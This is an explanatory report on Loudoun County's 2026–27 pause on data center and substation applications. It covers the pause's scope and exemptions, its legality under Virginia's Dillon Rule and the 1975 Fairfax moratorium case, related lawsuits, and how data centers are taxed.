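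The warning about uncertainty was stronger in September than in November. The September proposal would have put at risk permissions that companies with exempted projects already held and may have spent money on. The pause delays companies that have not yet applied, but they know when it is due to end. They are more uncertain about what Phase 2 will require, and they would face that uncertainty with or without a pause.

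Still, the coalition has a point about how often the rules have changed. The county restricted data centers in December 2023, ended by-right approval in March 2025 and stopped accepting new applications in November 2026. Companies plan their sites years ahead, so a developer that bought land in 2022 could have faced all three changes before it was ready to build, and might reasonably doubt that the next rules will last.

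On August 31, the day before the Board discussed the exempted projects, President Donald Trump argued that communities should welcome data centers as a source of economic growth. Supporters at the Board's meeting made the same argument about Loudoun, citing thousands of jobs and millions of dollars in investment.

Many residents thought the county was doing too little. Neighbors who spoke on September 1 asked for tighter restrictions and worried about the power grid and their utility bills. Michelle Jurgens lives near the George Washington University campus, where Amazon still planned to build at the time. She told FOX 5 DC that people nearby were already looking to sell their homes. She and her husband had considered it too, "but then its like where do you go."

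The Piedmont Environmental Council favors a moratorium across Virginia. Loudoun's supervisors can't stop a developer from applying in the next county instead, but a statewide moratorium would. Spanberger opposes a statewide halt, so one is unlikely for now.

The more immediate problem for residents who already live beside data center sites is that the pause applies to future decisions. FOX 5 DC reported in August that about 100 more data centers were in the works, in addition to the roughly 250 the county already had. Briskman and TeKrony's proposal would have brought some of those projects back before the public. The pause that won seven votes was aimed at applications awaiting a Board decision and those not yet filed.

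## What the pause stops and what it leaves running

The pause mainly affects decisions the Board makes. It delays special exceptions and rezonings for data centers and substations. County staff can still approve site plans and building permits, and contractors can still build. How the pause affects a company therefore depends on which approvals it still needed in the fall of 2026.

### Which applications have to wait

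EcoPortal reports that the pause applies to legislative applications. Nearly every data center proposed since March 2025 needs one, and so does a typical substation.

The effect on applications the county already had is less clear. ServerNews describes a halt to accepting new applications, while Cornfield (2026), in *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects*, writes that supervisors voted to delay approvals. The pause most likely does both. If the Board decided pending cases as usual during the pause, it would clear many of them by September 2027, and the county would not need the several extra months that ServerNews expects it to spend on the backlog. An applicant already waiting in November 2026 might not get a vote until early 2028.

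The Board voted for the pause on November 17 but backdated it to September 15. The pause therefore appears to cover applications filed in the two months before the vote, and it ends two months sooner than it would have if the Board had counted from November 17. Decisions the Board made in those two months seem to stand. It approved the Golden Substation on November 5, and reports of the pause don't mention any plan to undo that.

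The possible exception for grid reliability would not be automatic, because the applicant would still have to persuade the Board. ServerNews doesn't mention an exception, but it counts reliability substations separately from others, which suggests that the county considers the distinction important.

The Golden Substation shows how hard it can be to draw that line. Supporters called it a reliability project for eastern Loudoun, according to All Virginia News. But the vote came after Dominion agreed to supply a nearby Vantage data center campus about 12 years earlier than planned, so the case for the substation also rested on one data center company's needs. Briskman, TeKrony and Randall voted against it. The exception could cover many substations if the Board accepts arguments like the one for Golden, but it will cover very few if the Board insists that a substation serve reliability alone.

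### Construction has not stopped

Some headlines gave the impression that building would stop. Cornfield's article also ran under a headline saying that Loudoun "Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months," and w.media wrote in July of a move to pause "new data center builds." Yurrita more accurately described a pause on data center applications, though this is a little broad because companies can still file administrative ones.

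An owner who already has a special exception from the Board can still submit a site plan, get building permits and start work. Companies can also finish buildings under construction and install newer computers in old ones.

The pause is unlikely to stop data center construction in Loudoun, even for a day. The county's economic development department used to advertise on its website that Loudoun had not had "a single day without data center construction" in more than 14 years, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council.

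### The 33 active applications

ServerNews reported in November that the county had 33 active applications for data centers and substations:

| What the application proposes | Applications |
|---|---|
| Data center only | 10 |
| Substation that is not solely for grid reliability | 12 |
| Substation for grid reliability | 1 |
| Data center and substation together | 10 |
| **Total** | **33** |

Twenty of the applications involve a data center and 23 involve a substation. Thirteen, more than a third of the total, are for a substation alone. The pause is therefore a larger obstacle for the electricity network than its usual name, a data center moratorium, suggests.

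Only one application is clearly for reliability. The exception matters most for the 12 other standalone substations, because they include projects with mixed purposes. Their applicants have an incentive to emphasize the benefits to the wider grid.

The 23 applications that involve a substation are not the same as the 23 data center projects that the Board exempted from Phase 1; the matching numbers are a coincidence. The list of 33 can't include all the exempted projects, since only 20 of its applications involve a data center. It probably omits most or all of them, because they are mainly going through administrative review, which the pause doesn't cover.

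### The exemption the Board granted in 2025

The Board ended by-right approval in March 2025, but it let many applications already under review continue under the old procedure. It did this through a separate resolution, which the county calls the Grandfathering Resolution.

According to McGuireWoods and Virginia Business, the company had to have submitted its application before February 12, 2025, the date of the Board's public hearing on Phase 1, and the project had to be more than 500 feet from homes. The company also had to keep pursuing approval "diligently" and could not substantially modify the application. Projects closer to homes need a special exception, with the usual public hearings (Schneider and Stolley, 2025).

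The resolution covers both administrative and legislative applications, but the pause affects them differently. A company with an exempted site plan can proceed. A company with an exempted rezoning doesn't need a special exception for the data center itself, but the Board must still approve the rezoning, so the company presumably has to wait.

The Board adopted Phase 1 by 7–2 but the exemption by only 5–4, with Briskman, TeKrony, Turner and Sylvia Glass opposed. *Action Report of the March 18, 2025, Board of Supervisors Business Meeting* (Hemstreet, 2025), the county administrator's record, shows that Briskman first tried to remove administrative applications from the resolution, which failed 4–5 with the same four supervisors in favor. Kershner and Umstattd, who voted against Phase 1, cast two of the five votes to exempt pending projects from it.

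Supervisors also made the 500-foot rule more flexible. Briskman proposed letting a company redesign a project that was too close to homes so that it qualified for the exemption, but only if the Board had approved the project at an earlier stage. Matthew Letourneau moved to drop that condition, and the Board agreed 8–1. Two weeks later, TeKrony had her vote changed from yes to no, making the official count 7–2. She objected that the motion let companies revise applications that didn't comply with the buffer.

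The flexible version has some merit because a company that moves its building farther from homes gives the neighbors part of what they wanted. But the neighbors lose the public hearing that a special exception would have required, and 500 feet may not be enough to prevent some problems, particularly noise.

The ban on substantial modifications also has an exception. For legislative applications, the resolution defines these modifications to include a new use, a different land area, or a building that needs special permission to exceed the district's limits on height or floor area. Such changes don't disqualify a project if the Board, the Planning Commission or county staff asked for them. Without this exception, applicants would have had good reason to refuse the county's suggestions.

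### The attempt to end it for 23 projects

Reports differ slightly on how many projects the exemption covered. Datacenter Dynamics reported 22 data center applications in review in March 2025, while Turner told Virginia Business that the vote exempted 24. By September 2026, FOX 5 DC was reporting 23 unbuilt projects. These are probably almost the same projects, in which case very few had been completed in a year and a half.

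Shortly before the September 1 meeting, the Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy described Briskman and TeKrony's proposal for these projects as a repeal of the exemption, aimed at administrative applications. After the meeting, FOX 5 DC reported that the proposal would have put an expiration date on the projects. Unlike an immediate repeal, a deadline would give companies close to approval a chance to finish.

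When the Board postponed the proposal on September 1, it wanted the county attorney's opinion so it would be ready to pass the resolution if it chose to. The exemption evidently remained in place after the October 6 meeting, since ServerNews described it as still in force on November 20.

The proposal may be closer to passing than the delay suggests. Four supervisors opposed the exemption in 2025. If all four would now vote to end it, Briskman and TeKrony need only one more vote. Randall voted for the exemption but later opposed the Golden Substation, so she might provide that vote. However, her vote on one substation is weak evidence of how she would treat companies that had relied on a promise from the Board.

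### Do the owners have a vested right?

A vested right would protect an owner even if the Board repealed the exemption. Virginia's test is in section 15.2-2307 of the state code, and an owner has to meet all three parts of it:

- The owner has obtained, or benefits from, a "significant affirmative governmental act" that is still in effect and allows a specific project.
- The owner has relied on that act in good faith.
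- The owner has taken on extensive obligations or spent substantial sums while diligently pursuing the project in reliance on the act.

The statute's examples of government acts that count include a rezoning for a specific use, a special exception with conditions, and an approved site plan. Submitting an application, which is an act of the owner rather than the government, isn't on the list.

The 23 projects therefore probably don't all have the same protection. A company that has spent millions of dollars on engineering and equipment because its site plan was approved has a strong claim. If staff are still reviewing the plan, a company that has spent just as much has a much weaker claim, unless it can point to an earlier approval, such as a rezoning specifically for the data center.

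The second company might argue that the 2025 exemption is the government act it needs. The Board passed a formal resolution, and the company kept spending money because of it. The resolution also required the company to pursue its application diligently, which resembles the third part of the test. But the resolution only lets staff continue reviewing the application without a special exception, and staff could still find that the plan breaks a rule. A court could reasonably decide that the resolution does not allow a specific project.

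Supporters of repeal have a good answer to the claim of vested rights. In 2025, the Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy argued that state law already protected owners with vested rights, so they didn't need a county exemption as well. On this view, Briskman and TeKrony's proposal would affect only companies without vested rights, since the others could still build.

This is right, but it doesn't remove the risk of lawsuits. Someone has to decide which projects qualify, and with this much money at stake, a company that is turned down is likely to sue. The county could have to defend many separate cases with different facts. Delay also helps the companies, because each site plan that staff approve gives its owner a much stronger claim. A repeal in 2027 would therefore probably affect fewer projects than one in September 2026 would have.

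### Amazon's plan for the George Washington University campus

The pause turned out not to cover Amazon's plan for the university's former campus in Ashburn. The plan did not qualify for the exemption, because Amazon filed its site plan in July 2026, more than 17 months after the cutoff. Amazon relied instead on the 1972 zoning ordinance and the 2000 ruling on offices.

The pause Briskman proposed in July could have stopped the plan because it covered site plans, but the adopted version probably would not have. If the zoning administrator had not declared the 2000 ruling obsolete, staff might have had to approve four data centers during the moratorium.

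Amazon's claim to a vested right looked weak. Buying the campus was a substantial expense, but the test also requires a government act that allows a specific project. The 2000 ruling was a general interpretation of the zoning rules, and staff had not approved Amazon's site plan. A court might still have found that the administrator was wrong to abandon a 26-year-old policy two days after Amazon filed. That argument is about what the 1972 ordinance permits, so Amazon could have won it without a vested right.

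Both sides therefore had reason to settle. Alnwick reported on October 21 that Amazon was dropping the data centers. Amazon agreed to give the county 25 acres, a little over a fifth of the campus. The settlement ended this dispute, but the pause does not prevent another owner of land under the 1972 ordinance from trying the same approach.

### How much companies can still build

County staff counted 61.5 million square feet of potential development in early 2025, before Phase 1. Some of that space now needs a special exception, so the total is not the amount that companies can build despite the pause. No published figure separates the space that still needs a Board vote from the space that doesn't.

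Recent construction gives a better estimate for a single year. Loudoun's data center space has grown from 46 million to about 51 million square feet since February 2025, or roughly 3 million a year. It grew by an average of about 5 million a year from 2020 to 2025. If the pause doesn't slow projects that already have permission, companies will probably add 3 to 5 million square feet during its 12 months, equal to 15 to 25 buildings of the county's average size.

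There seem to be enough projects to keep up that pace. If each of the 23 exempted projects were a single building of average size, they would total 4.6 million square feet. The 6 million square feet that the county listed separately in 2025 was probably still under construction, though companies may have finished some of it since. Owners who won a rezoning or a special exception before the pause can also build, and neither figure includes their projects.

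The amount of electricity is harder to estimate. The 600-megawatt project that the Board rejected in March 2024 had a floor area of either 2.9 or 4.9 million square feet, depending on which of Turner's figures is correct, so it would have used about 120 to 205 watts per square foot. At those rates, a year of construction would add roughly 0.4 to 1 gigawatt of demand once the buildings were full. The county's total demand grew by an average of about 0.6 gigawatts a year from 2018 to 2025. This estimate is rough because it is based on one proposal, and newer AI chips could raise it.

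Much of the 61.5 million square feet may not be built for a long time because, even at the lower rate, it would need about 7.4 gigawatts, well above the 5.33 gigawatts that the whole county used in 2025. Some companies already can't get enough power. Vantage runs one of its Sterling data centers on gas turbines around the clock because Dominion originally told it to expect no grid connection until 2040, according to All Virginia News. Projects like this could wait much longer for electricity than the pause lasts.

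### Three projects during the pause

Suppose three companies each want to build a 200,000-square-foot data center on industrial land in Loudoun.

The first company filed its site plan in December 2024, so it met the deadline for the exemption. Its building was originally 450 feet from the nearest home, which was too close, so in 2025 the company moved it to 520 feet away and kept the exemption. Staff can approve the site plan during the pause without a hearing or a Board vote, and the company can then get its building permits.

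But if the building needs a new substation, the company will probably need a special exception, and the pause delays those. The Board could let the application proceed if the substation would also make the grid more reliable. Otherwise, the company might finish the building and have no way to power it. The company also has reason to hurry, because the Board could end the exemption before staff approve its plan.

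The second company applied for a special exception in March 2026 and was waiting for the Planning Commission when the pause began. It can't expect a decision before September 2027, and the backlog could push the Board's vote into 2028. The county should have its new standards by then. Staff plan to bring a draft to the Planning Commission in February 2027, but that leaves only a few months to adopt the standards by the end of spring.

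A company with a pending application may have to redesign its building to meet the new standards. The Board could instead let pending applications continue under the old standards, as it did for some projects in 2025, but this would defeat much of the purpose of the pause. The company has already paid for land, drawings and consultants, and it will keep paying to hold the site while it waits. It also has the most to gain from a clear answer on which standards will apply.

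The third company buys its land in December 2026 and has not applied for anything. It can't file until September 2027, and its application will then join the line behind those the county deferred. If its case takes 18 months, the Board would vote in early 2029, and the company would still need a site plan after that.

Even so, the pause itself may do this company very little harm. It can use the time to survey the site, talk to neighbors and ask Dominion when power will be available. Once the county publishes the new standards, the company can design the building to meet them from the start. If preparing its application would have taken nine months anyway, the pause won't delay its filing.

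## Whether Virginia law allows a county to pause applications

Virginia's zoning laws do not expressly let counties stop accepting development applications, and in 1975 the state's highest court struck down a Fairfax County freeze on site plans for that reason. The court did not decide whether a county can postpone decisions made by its supervisors, such as rezonings and special exceptions. Those are the decisions Loudoun has postponed, so the pause may be lawful, but nobody can be sure until a court rules or the General Assembly changes the law.

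### How courts apply the Dillon Rule

Under the Dillon Rule, a Virginia court first asks whether a county had the power to act, and only then whether it acted reasonably. The court looks for a statute that expressly grants the power. If it finds none, it asks whether the power necessarily follows from another power the state has granted. If it does not, the court rules against the county, even if the measure was reasonable.

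Courts have applied the rule strictly, even to small matters. In 1968 the state's highest court held that Virginia Beach could not charge a fee for examining subdivision plats, the maps that divide land into lots, because no statute expressly allowed one. The General Assembly authorized such fees two years later. In 1969 a state commission proposed reversing the rule for cities and certain counties, but the General Assembly rejected the proposal. The Supreme Court of Virginia described both episodes in *Bd. of Sup'rs of Fairfax Cty. v. Horne* (1975), the state's leading case on moratoria.

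Courts are much more lenient once a county has shown that it has the power to act. They uphold a zoning decision if its reasonableness is "fairly debatable," meaning roughly that sensible people could disagree about it. Loudoun could probably meet that standard, since it is rewriting its rules and has a schedule for finishing. Its main legal risk is that a court finds it had no power to adopt the pause.

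### Fairfax County's freeze

On January 7, 1974, the Fairfax County Board of Supervisors cited "unprecedented and rapid growth" and adopted an emergency ordinance to freeze development applications across the county for almost 18 months. The county was preparing a new comprehensive plan, zoning ordinance and zoning map, and it expected to adopt the full map by June 30, 1975. Until then, it would not accept or approve site plans, preliminary subdivision plats, special permits or special exceptions, or consider rezonings. The ordinance exempted public facilities and left earlier approvals in force.

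Fairfax wanted to prevent a "race of diligence," in which owners would hurry to file under the old rules before the county finished the new ones. Loudoun has a similar problem with Phase 2.

The county had skipped the steps that state law requires for a zoning ordinance. It then followed those steps and adopted nearly the same measure again on March 4. Meanwhile, several landowners submitted site plans or plats for projects that the existing zoning allowed. County officials rejected the plans and plats solely because of the freeze, and the owners sued.

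The evidence at the trial, which began in July 1974, did not help the county much. Staff had continued to process at least 70 plans and plats that owners had filed by January 7. Of those filed later, staff had rejected 45 and accepted 107 under guidelines meant to prevent unfair results. The county had feared that owners would rush to file before a freeze, but filings did not rise significantly in the 11 months after the possibility became public in February 1973.

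In August the trial court ruled that the emergency ordinance was arbitrary and that Fairfax County had no authority to adopt either version. It ordered the county to accept plats and site plans and process them promptly. The county appealed.

### Why the court ruled against Fairfax

The Supreme Court of Virginia upheld the trial court's order because Fairfax lacked authority to impose the freeze, so better evidence of a rush to file probably would not have changed the outcome.

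Fairfax had argued that it could act under its general police power, which lets a government protect public health, safety and welfare. The court answered that the Dillon Rule was still in force, so a county could not rely on a general power the state had not delegated to it.

The county also argued that the state's planning laws authorized the freeze, at least by implication, but the court found the opposite. The subdivision law required local officials to act promptly. If they had not decided on a plat within 60 days, for example, the owner could give notice and then ask a court to decide. The zoning law listed what a local ordinance could contain, including site plan requirements and one temporary measure, for newly annexed land. It did not provide for suspending the filing of site plans, even in urgent circumstances, and the court considered that omission significant.

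Fairfax also cited legal scholars and many cases from other states. The court found that most of those cases differed from Fairfax's. In four of them, the local government had express authority or a broad constitutional grant of power, which Virginia counties lacked. In another four, the local government had temporarily rezoned land without freezing development. The court concluded that the General Assembly had balanced property rights against public welfare, and that any change to that balance was up to the Assembly.

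The court also distinguished site plan approval from zoning. Approving a site plan is a "ministerial" act, so a court can order officials to approve a plan that meets the rules. Zoning is a legislative act, which involves judgment. The landowners wanted approval for plats and site plans, so they had not challenged the freeze on rezonings and special exceptions. The court said it would "assume, without deciding" that this part of the freeze was valid.

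Lawyers have often read the decision more broadly. *The Recurring Quixotic Quest for Zoning Moratoria in Northern Virginia* (2013), a comment by the law firm Bean, Kinney & Korman on a proposed freeze in Arlington, states that the court held zoning moratoria illegal in Virginia. That is a fair prediction of how a court might extend the reasoning, but the ruling itself covers only plats and site plans.

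### What Loudoun's own lawyers advised

Loudoun County used to take the broad view as well. It told residents in a statement on its website that the Board had no legal authority to adopt a moratorium on new data center applications, because state law required the Board to consider each rezoning or special exception on its merits. The statement is undated, but it mentions the December 2023 zoning ordinance and describes data centers as still by-right in some districts, so the county probably wrote it between then and March 2025.

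County Attorney Leo Rogers gave the Board similar advice in July 2026. According to Venable, Rogers said the Supreme Court of Virginia had determined that moratoria are generally not permitted. He said exceptions are narrow, such as when Virginia Beach delayed building permits during a water crisis. Rogers also warned that a pause probably could not cover applications that staff decide.

Loudoun might compare its strained electricity grid to Virginia Beach's water shortage, since in both cases new buildings would need something in short supply. But Loudoun doesn't run the grid, and a data center that can't get a connection usually has to wait for one anyway. The Board also justified the pause mainly by its need to finish the new rules, which is much closer to Fairfax's reason than to Virginia Beach's. And Rogers offered the water crisis only as an example of what might support a moratorium.

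Press accounts of the November vote do not include the conclusions of the legal analysis due on September 15. The best public clue is the scope of the pause, which excludes site plans and covers only applications the Board decides itself. Under both Rogers's July advice and the Fairfax case, those are the applications the county has the most freedom to pause.

### Does the Fairfax ruling reach the Board's own decisions?

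The two measures differ in several ways that could matter to a court:

| | Fairfax, 1974–75 | Loudoun, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Almost 18 months | 12 months |
| **Projects affected** | Most development | Data centers and substations |
| **Site plans** | Frozen | Not frozen |
| **Rezonings and special exceptions** | Frozen | Frozen, with possible exceptions for grid reliability |
| **Reason** | New plan, ordinance and map | New data center standards |

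Loudoun's best argument is that a company waiting for a vote on a special exception loses much less than the Fairfax owners did, because nobody has a right to a special exception. The Fairfax owners had a right to approval if their site plans met the rules, and the freeze took that right away for a year and a half.

State law also gives the Board some control over timing. The list of zoning powers that the court examined in 1975 is now section 15.2-2286 of the Code of Virginia. It lets a governing body reserve the power to grant special exceptions and sets no deadline for deciding them. It allows a "reasonable time" to decide rezonings, and a local ordinance may limit consideration of proposed amendments to set intervals. The county could argue that these provisions imply a power to postpone decisions while it revises its standards.

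A company challenging the pause would answer that the Dillon Rule requires a source for every power, even a mild one, and that the power to refuse an application after a hearing does not automatically include the power to refuse to hear it. The company can contest the reasons for a denial in court, but if the county postpones its application, it can contest only the delay. The company could also point out that the list still has no provision for a moratorium, although the General Assembly has amended the section in more than 30 different years since 1975.

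The county's old statement would also help the company. It doesn't bind a court, and the county could argue that it was referring to a ban on approvals, while the pause only delays them. But the county also said in the statement that the Board could not adopt a moratorium on new applications, which is hard to distinguish from the pause.

Loudoun seems to have the better argument for postponing votes on pending special exceptions, but its argument for refusing new applications is weaker. State law allows an owner to start a rezoning by petition and directs a planning commission that receives such a petition to forward it to the governing body. A county that won't accept the petition therefore denies the owner a procedure that the legislature created.

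The provision for set intervals might solve this problem, but only if Loudoun has written the intervals into its zoning ordinance. It isn't clear from press accounts whether the Board amended the ordinance in November or adopted a policy for scheduling cases. An amendment would have needed a referral to the Planning Commission and a public hearing, and without them it would be open to challenge whatever it contained. A policy would not have needed those steps, but the county could not rely on the provision to support it, because the provision concerns what an ordinance may contain.

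The September 15 starting date could cause further legal trouble, because a company that applied in October did so when no pause existed. Even Fairfax kept processing plans that owners had filed by the day it adopted its freeze.

The Board could also have stopped new data centers by removing them from the zoning ordinance's list of permitted uses, since state law expressly allows it to amend the list. An opinion piece in the Royal Examiner, a news site in Front Royal, argues that officials exaggerate the legal risk of doing this. It notes that Warrenton has banned data centers and that Frederick County's attorney presented removing them from every district as one of four options.

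This route has a firmer legal basis than a moratorium, but it would be slow. Phase 1, a smaller change, took Loudoun about 13 months, and Phase 2 should be ready sooner than that. A ban would also block projects that supervisors might want to approve.

### The 12-month deadline for rezonings

The same section of state law contains a deadline that could end the pause early for some companies. A county must decide on a proposed zoning amendment within a reasonable time "which shall not exceed 12 months," unless the applicant agrees to wait longer or withdraws. A rezoning counts as an amendment because it changes the zoning map. The deadline provision does not mention special exceptions, which change neither the map nor the text of the ordinance.

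A new version of the section takes effect on January 1, 2027. It adds a provision about housing on land owned by nonprofit organizations and keeps the 12-month deadline.

The deadline for deciding rezonings might explain why the Board chose a 12-month pause. If a company files a rezoning application on September 15, 2026, the county has until September 15, 2027, the day the pause ends, to decide. With a longer pause, the county would have missed the deadline for applications filed near the start. But no supervisor is known to have given this reason, and the Phase 2 schedule explains the length at least as well.

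If the Board chose the length of the pause for this reason, it only partly protects the county. The law requires the county to act within a reasonable time, which may be shorter than the twelve-month maximum. Rezonings filed before September 15 also reach the twelve-month limit before the pause ends.

Suppose a company filed a rezoning application for a data center on June 1, 2026. The county has until June 1, 2027, to decide, but the pause runs for 106 days past that date. If the backlog then delays the decision until January 2028, it will be seven months late.

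The county's simplest solution is to ask the company for more time. The company may well agree, because the board could easily vote no if it had to decide during the pause. State law also lets a county refuse to reconsider substantially the same petition for up to a year. If Loudoun's ordinance includes that rule, a denial in May 2027 could delay reconsideration until May 2028, and waiting for the pause to end would be faster.

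If the company refuses to wait, the Board could make an exception and vote by June 1. It might have the new standards by then if Phase 2 finishes on time. Leaving the case with the Planning Commission would not delay it for long. The commission has 100 days from its first meeting after the referral to report on a zoning amendment. If it does not report by then, state law counts that as the commission's approval, and the Board would still have to make the final decision.

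The Board could also miss the deadline. The law does not make approval automatic when a rezoning decision is late, so the company would probably have to ask a court to order a vote. If the court did so, the Board could still vote against the rezoning.

A company that applied for a special exception on June 1 has a weaker case. It could argue that the delay is unreasonable or that the Board has no power to impose it, but it can't point to a deadline for the Board's decision. Phase 1 made special exceptions the usual route for new data centers, so the pause is easier to defend for the kind of application it affects most.

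Site plans have much shorter deadlines. In a letter to the Royal Examiner, *Front Royal's Data Center Moratorium May Offer No Real Protection*, resident Kevin Cuddeback cites a 40-day limit for commercial site plans and argues that a stalled resubmission is approved automatically. If Loudoun had kept site plans in the pause, it could have faced lawsuits within weeks.

### How a company could challenge the pause

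A company that wants to sue may have only 30 days to do so. Section 15.2-2285 of the Code of Virginia, *Preparation and adoption of zoning ordinance and map and amendments thereto; appeal*, sets that limit for contesting a decision to adopt or not adopt a zoning ordinance or amendment, or to grant or not grant a special exception. The limit is "mandatory and jurisdictional," so a court can't hear a case filed late, even if the company has a good excuse.

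If the Board adopted the pause as a zoning amendment, the limit clearly applies, and companies have until December 17, 2026 to file. The limit may not apply to a scheduling policy, because the section doesn't mention such policies, but a cautious company would still file by that date.

Companies that apply later have a harder case because the deadline to sue may have passed. If staff turned away a developer's application in March 2027, the developer could say that its dispute began that day. The Fairfax owners likewise sued after officials had rejected their plans. The county would answer that the developer was contesting the November vote and was three months too late. The outcome could depend on whether the court sees the pause as a zoning amendment.

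The Fairfax case is a good guide to what a company could get if it successfully challenged the pause in court. The court would declare the pause invalid and order the county to accept and process applications. It would be unlikely to order the Board to approve a data center, because approval is left to the Board's judgment.

Courts can also void a zoning decision because of a procedural mistake. Bloomberg's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) describes how a dispute over newspaper advertising led courts to void the approvals for two huge data center campuses in neighboring Prince William County. Compass Datacenters abandoned its campus of more than 800 acres, while QTS was still fighting in court in May. Those rulings helped opponents of data centers, but a data center company could challenge Loudoun on similar grounds if the Board skipped a required notice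 or hearing.

Winning in court might not save a company much time. In Fairfax, just over seven months passed between the emergency ordinance and the trial court's order. At that pace, a ruling on Loudoun's pause would come in late June 2027, less than three months before the pause ends, and an appeal could easily last longer than the pause. After winning, the company would still need a favorable vote from the Board it had sued.

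Most companies therefore have little reason to challenge the pause. The most likely exceptions are companies losing a lot of money each month, such as one that has nearly finished a building but can't get permission for the substation to power it. A company whose rezoning application is past its 12-month deadline would have a stronger legal claim than most.

### The lawsuits companies have filed

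No lawsuit against the pause itself was publicly known by early December 2026. The two suits that Key reported on December 4 are about earlier denials. *Loudoun County Sued for $334M Over Data Center, Substation Denials* (Voltgrid News, 2026) gives more detail, relying on the local newspaper Loudoun Now.

Quantum Park LLC is asking for $184 million because the Board refused on October 20 to let it enlarge the area for buildings on an approved campus. The Board voted 7–2, with Kershner and Umstattd opposed. In her motion, Supervisor Sylvia Glass gave three reasons: the substations did not suit the uses planned for the area, the project did not fit the Comprehensive Plan, and it would further strain the electricity grid.

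Ox LLC is asking for $160 million, apparently over a substation near Dulles Airport that the Board rejected on September 15. The county said it denied a substation called Tech Park at Dulles that day but did not name Ox, so this is probably the same substation. The reported vote of 7–3 must be wrong, since the Board has nine members. The reported total of $334 million is also wrong, because the two claims add up to $344 million.

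The companies may have to show that they sued in time. If the 30-day limit applies, Quantum Park had until November 19 and Ox had until October 15. Voltgrid News notes that Loudoun Now did not report either filing date.

Umstattd told constituents on November 27 that paying both claims in full would cost the equivalent of a 20% increase in real estate tax bills. No court has ruled on whether the county owes the companies anything. A company that sued over the pause might find it harder to justify a claim of this size, because the pause delays projects without rejecting them.

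Supervisors had received letters threatening litigation before they voted on the pause. After the vote, according to Umstattd, a lawyer for several data center companies requested all of the Board's emails about data centers. Umstattd expects more lawsuits. The emails might show why supervisors rejected particular projects, which could help a company argue that a denial was arbitrary. They would matter less in a challenge to the pause, where the main issue is whether the Board had the power to adopt it.

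The two cases could still affect how much the pause matters. If the county wins, the Board will know that it can refuse individual data centers and substations because of the grid, and will have less need for a moratorium. If it loses, the Board may find in September 2027 that it has postponed projects it can't safely refuse.

### Attempts to change state law

The General Assembly could settle the question by passing a law that allows counties to adopt moratoria. In August 2026 Kenny Boddye, a supervisor in Prince William County, asked state leaders for something close to this. *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects* (Kiser, 2026) reports that he wanted "explicit authority" for local governments to defer decisions on data centers and similar projects while officials studied the effects on water, power and air quality.

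Boddye's request matches Loudoun's problem almost exactly, because the pause defers decisions that the Board makes. The request also suggests that Boddye doubted whether counties already have this power, though an official might reasonably ask for clear authority just to avoid lawsuits.

Other localities asked the state to act. Spotsylvania County urged a statewide moratorium, Kiser reports. On September 1, Stafford County's supervisors told staff to prepare letters asking Governor Spanberger for a special legislative session on data center rules, according to Potomac Local News' *Stafford supervisors seek state and federal data-center limits* (2026). If the legislature could not pass comprehensive rules quickly, Stafford wanted a temporary pause on new large-scale approvals. The supervisors later decided to appeal to the federal administration as well.

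The bill that legislators carried over to 2027 would also apply statewide, which Governor Spanberger opposes. A bill like the one Boddye wants seems more likely to win her support, since it would leave the choice to each locality and let counties that want data centers keep approving them.

Asking the General Assembly for new authority carries some risk for Loudoun. In the Fairfax case, the court gave weight to the legislature's refusal to relax the Dillon Rule. If legislators voted down a bill to let counties defer applications, a company could cite the vote as evidence that counties don't have that power. A bill that stalled would be much weaker evidence, because legislatures drop bills for many reasons.

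Even if a bill passed, it might come too late to help much with the current pause. New Virginia laws normally take effect on July 1, so a bill passed in the 2027 session would apply for only the last 11 weeks of the pause. It would help more if Phase 2 ran late again and the Board wanted to extend the pause beyond September.

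## What data centers pay the county and what a pause could cost

The pause will probably cost Loudoun some tax revenue even if nobody challenges it in court, but most of the loss should not appear until about 2030. Existing data centers will keep paying taxes, and so will the ones that companies can still build. The county would mainly lose a year or so of taxes on buildings the pause delays. A reasonable middle estimate is a one-time loss of $50 million, compared with the roughly $1.3 billion the county expects from data centers in fiscal 2027, which began on July 1, 2026.

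### The taxes on buildings and computers

Loudoun taxes a data center in two ways. It charges real estate tax on the land and building at the same rate that homeowners pay, which is $0.805 per $100 of assessed value for 2026, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. It also charges a yearly tax on the computers inside, which it treats as business personal property. That rate is $4.15 per $100, more than five times as high, and the Board has kept it there through 2027.

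Equipment attached to a data center, such as generators and cooling systems, can count as real estate. If so, the county must value it at cost less depreciation, not by the income it produces, according to the Virginia State Budget's *Real Property Tax* (2026).

The county values computers at a percentage of what the company originally paid, including shipping, installation and any sales tax. By March 1 each year, companies must declare the equipment they had in the county on January 1, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. A server that arrives on January 2 is therefore not taxed for that year. The county learns what equipment companies have only once a year, which makes the revenue hard to forecast.

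The taxable percentage of a computer's original cost falls quickly as it ages. Through 2025 it was 50% in the first year, then 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Robert Wertz, the county's commissioner of the revenue, changed the schedule for 2026 after consultants compared it with market values. The new percentages are 60, 45, 30, 15 and 10%, then 5% for anything older, according to *Virginia Loudoun County Property Tax Updates*, a notice from the tax consultancy DMA. Over the first five years they add up to 160% of the original cost instead of 150%, so the county collects slightly more, and sooner.

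### One building over six years

Suppose a company opens a 200,000-square-foot data center. The county assesses the land and building at $200 million, and the company fills it with $250 million of computers. For simplicity, the real estate value and both tax rates stay the same. The company replaces all the computers during the fifth year, at the same price.

| Tax year | Share of computer cost taxed | Tax on computers | Tax on land and building | Total |
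|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $6.2 million | $1.6 million | $7.8 million |
| 2 | 45% | $4.7 million | $1.6 million | $6.3 million |
| 3 | 30% | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $4.7 million |
| 4 | 15% | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |
| 5 | 10% | $1.0 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| 6 | 60% | $6.2 million | $1.6 million | $7.8 million |

If the company kept its old computers, it would pay about $2.1 million in the sixth year. Because it replaces them, it pays almost four times as much.

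Over its first five years, the building brings the county an average of $4.9 million a year, or about $25 per square foot, close to the current county average. A building full of AI chips could bring in far more, since the chips cost more than ordinary servers. The county's revenue can therefore grow without new buildings if existing ones install more expensive equipment.

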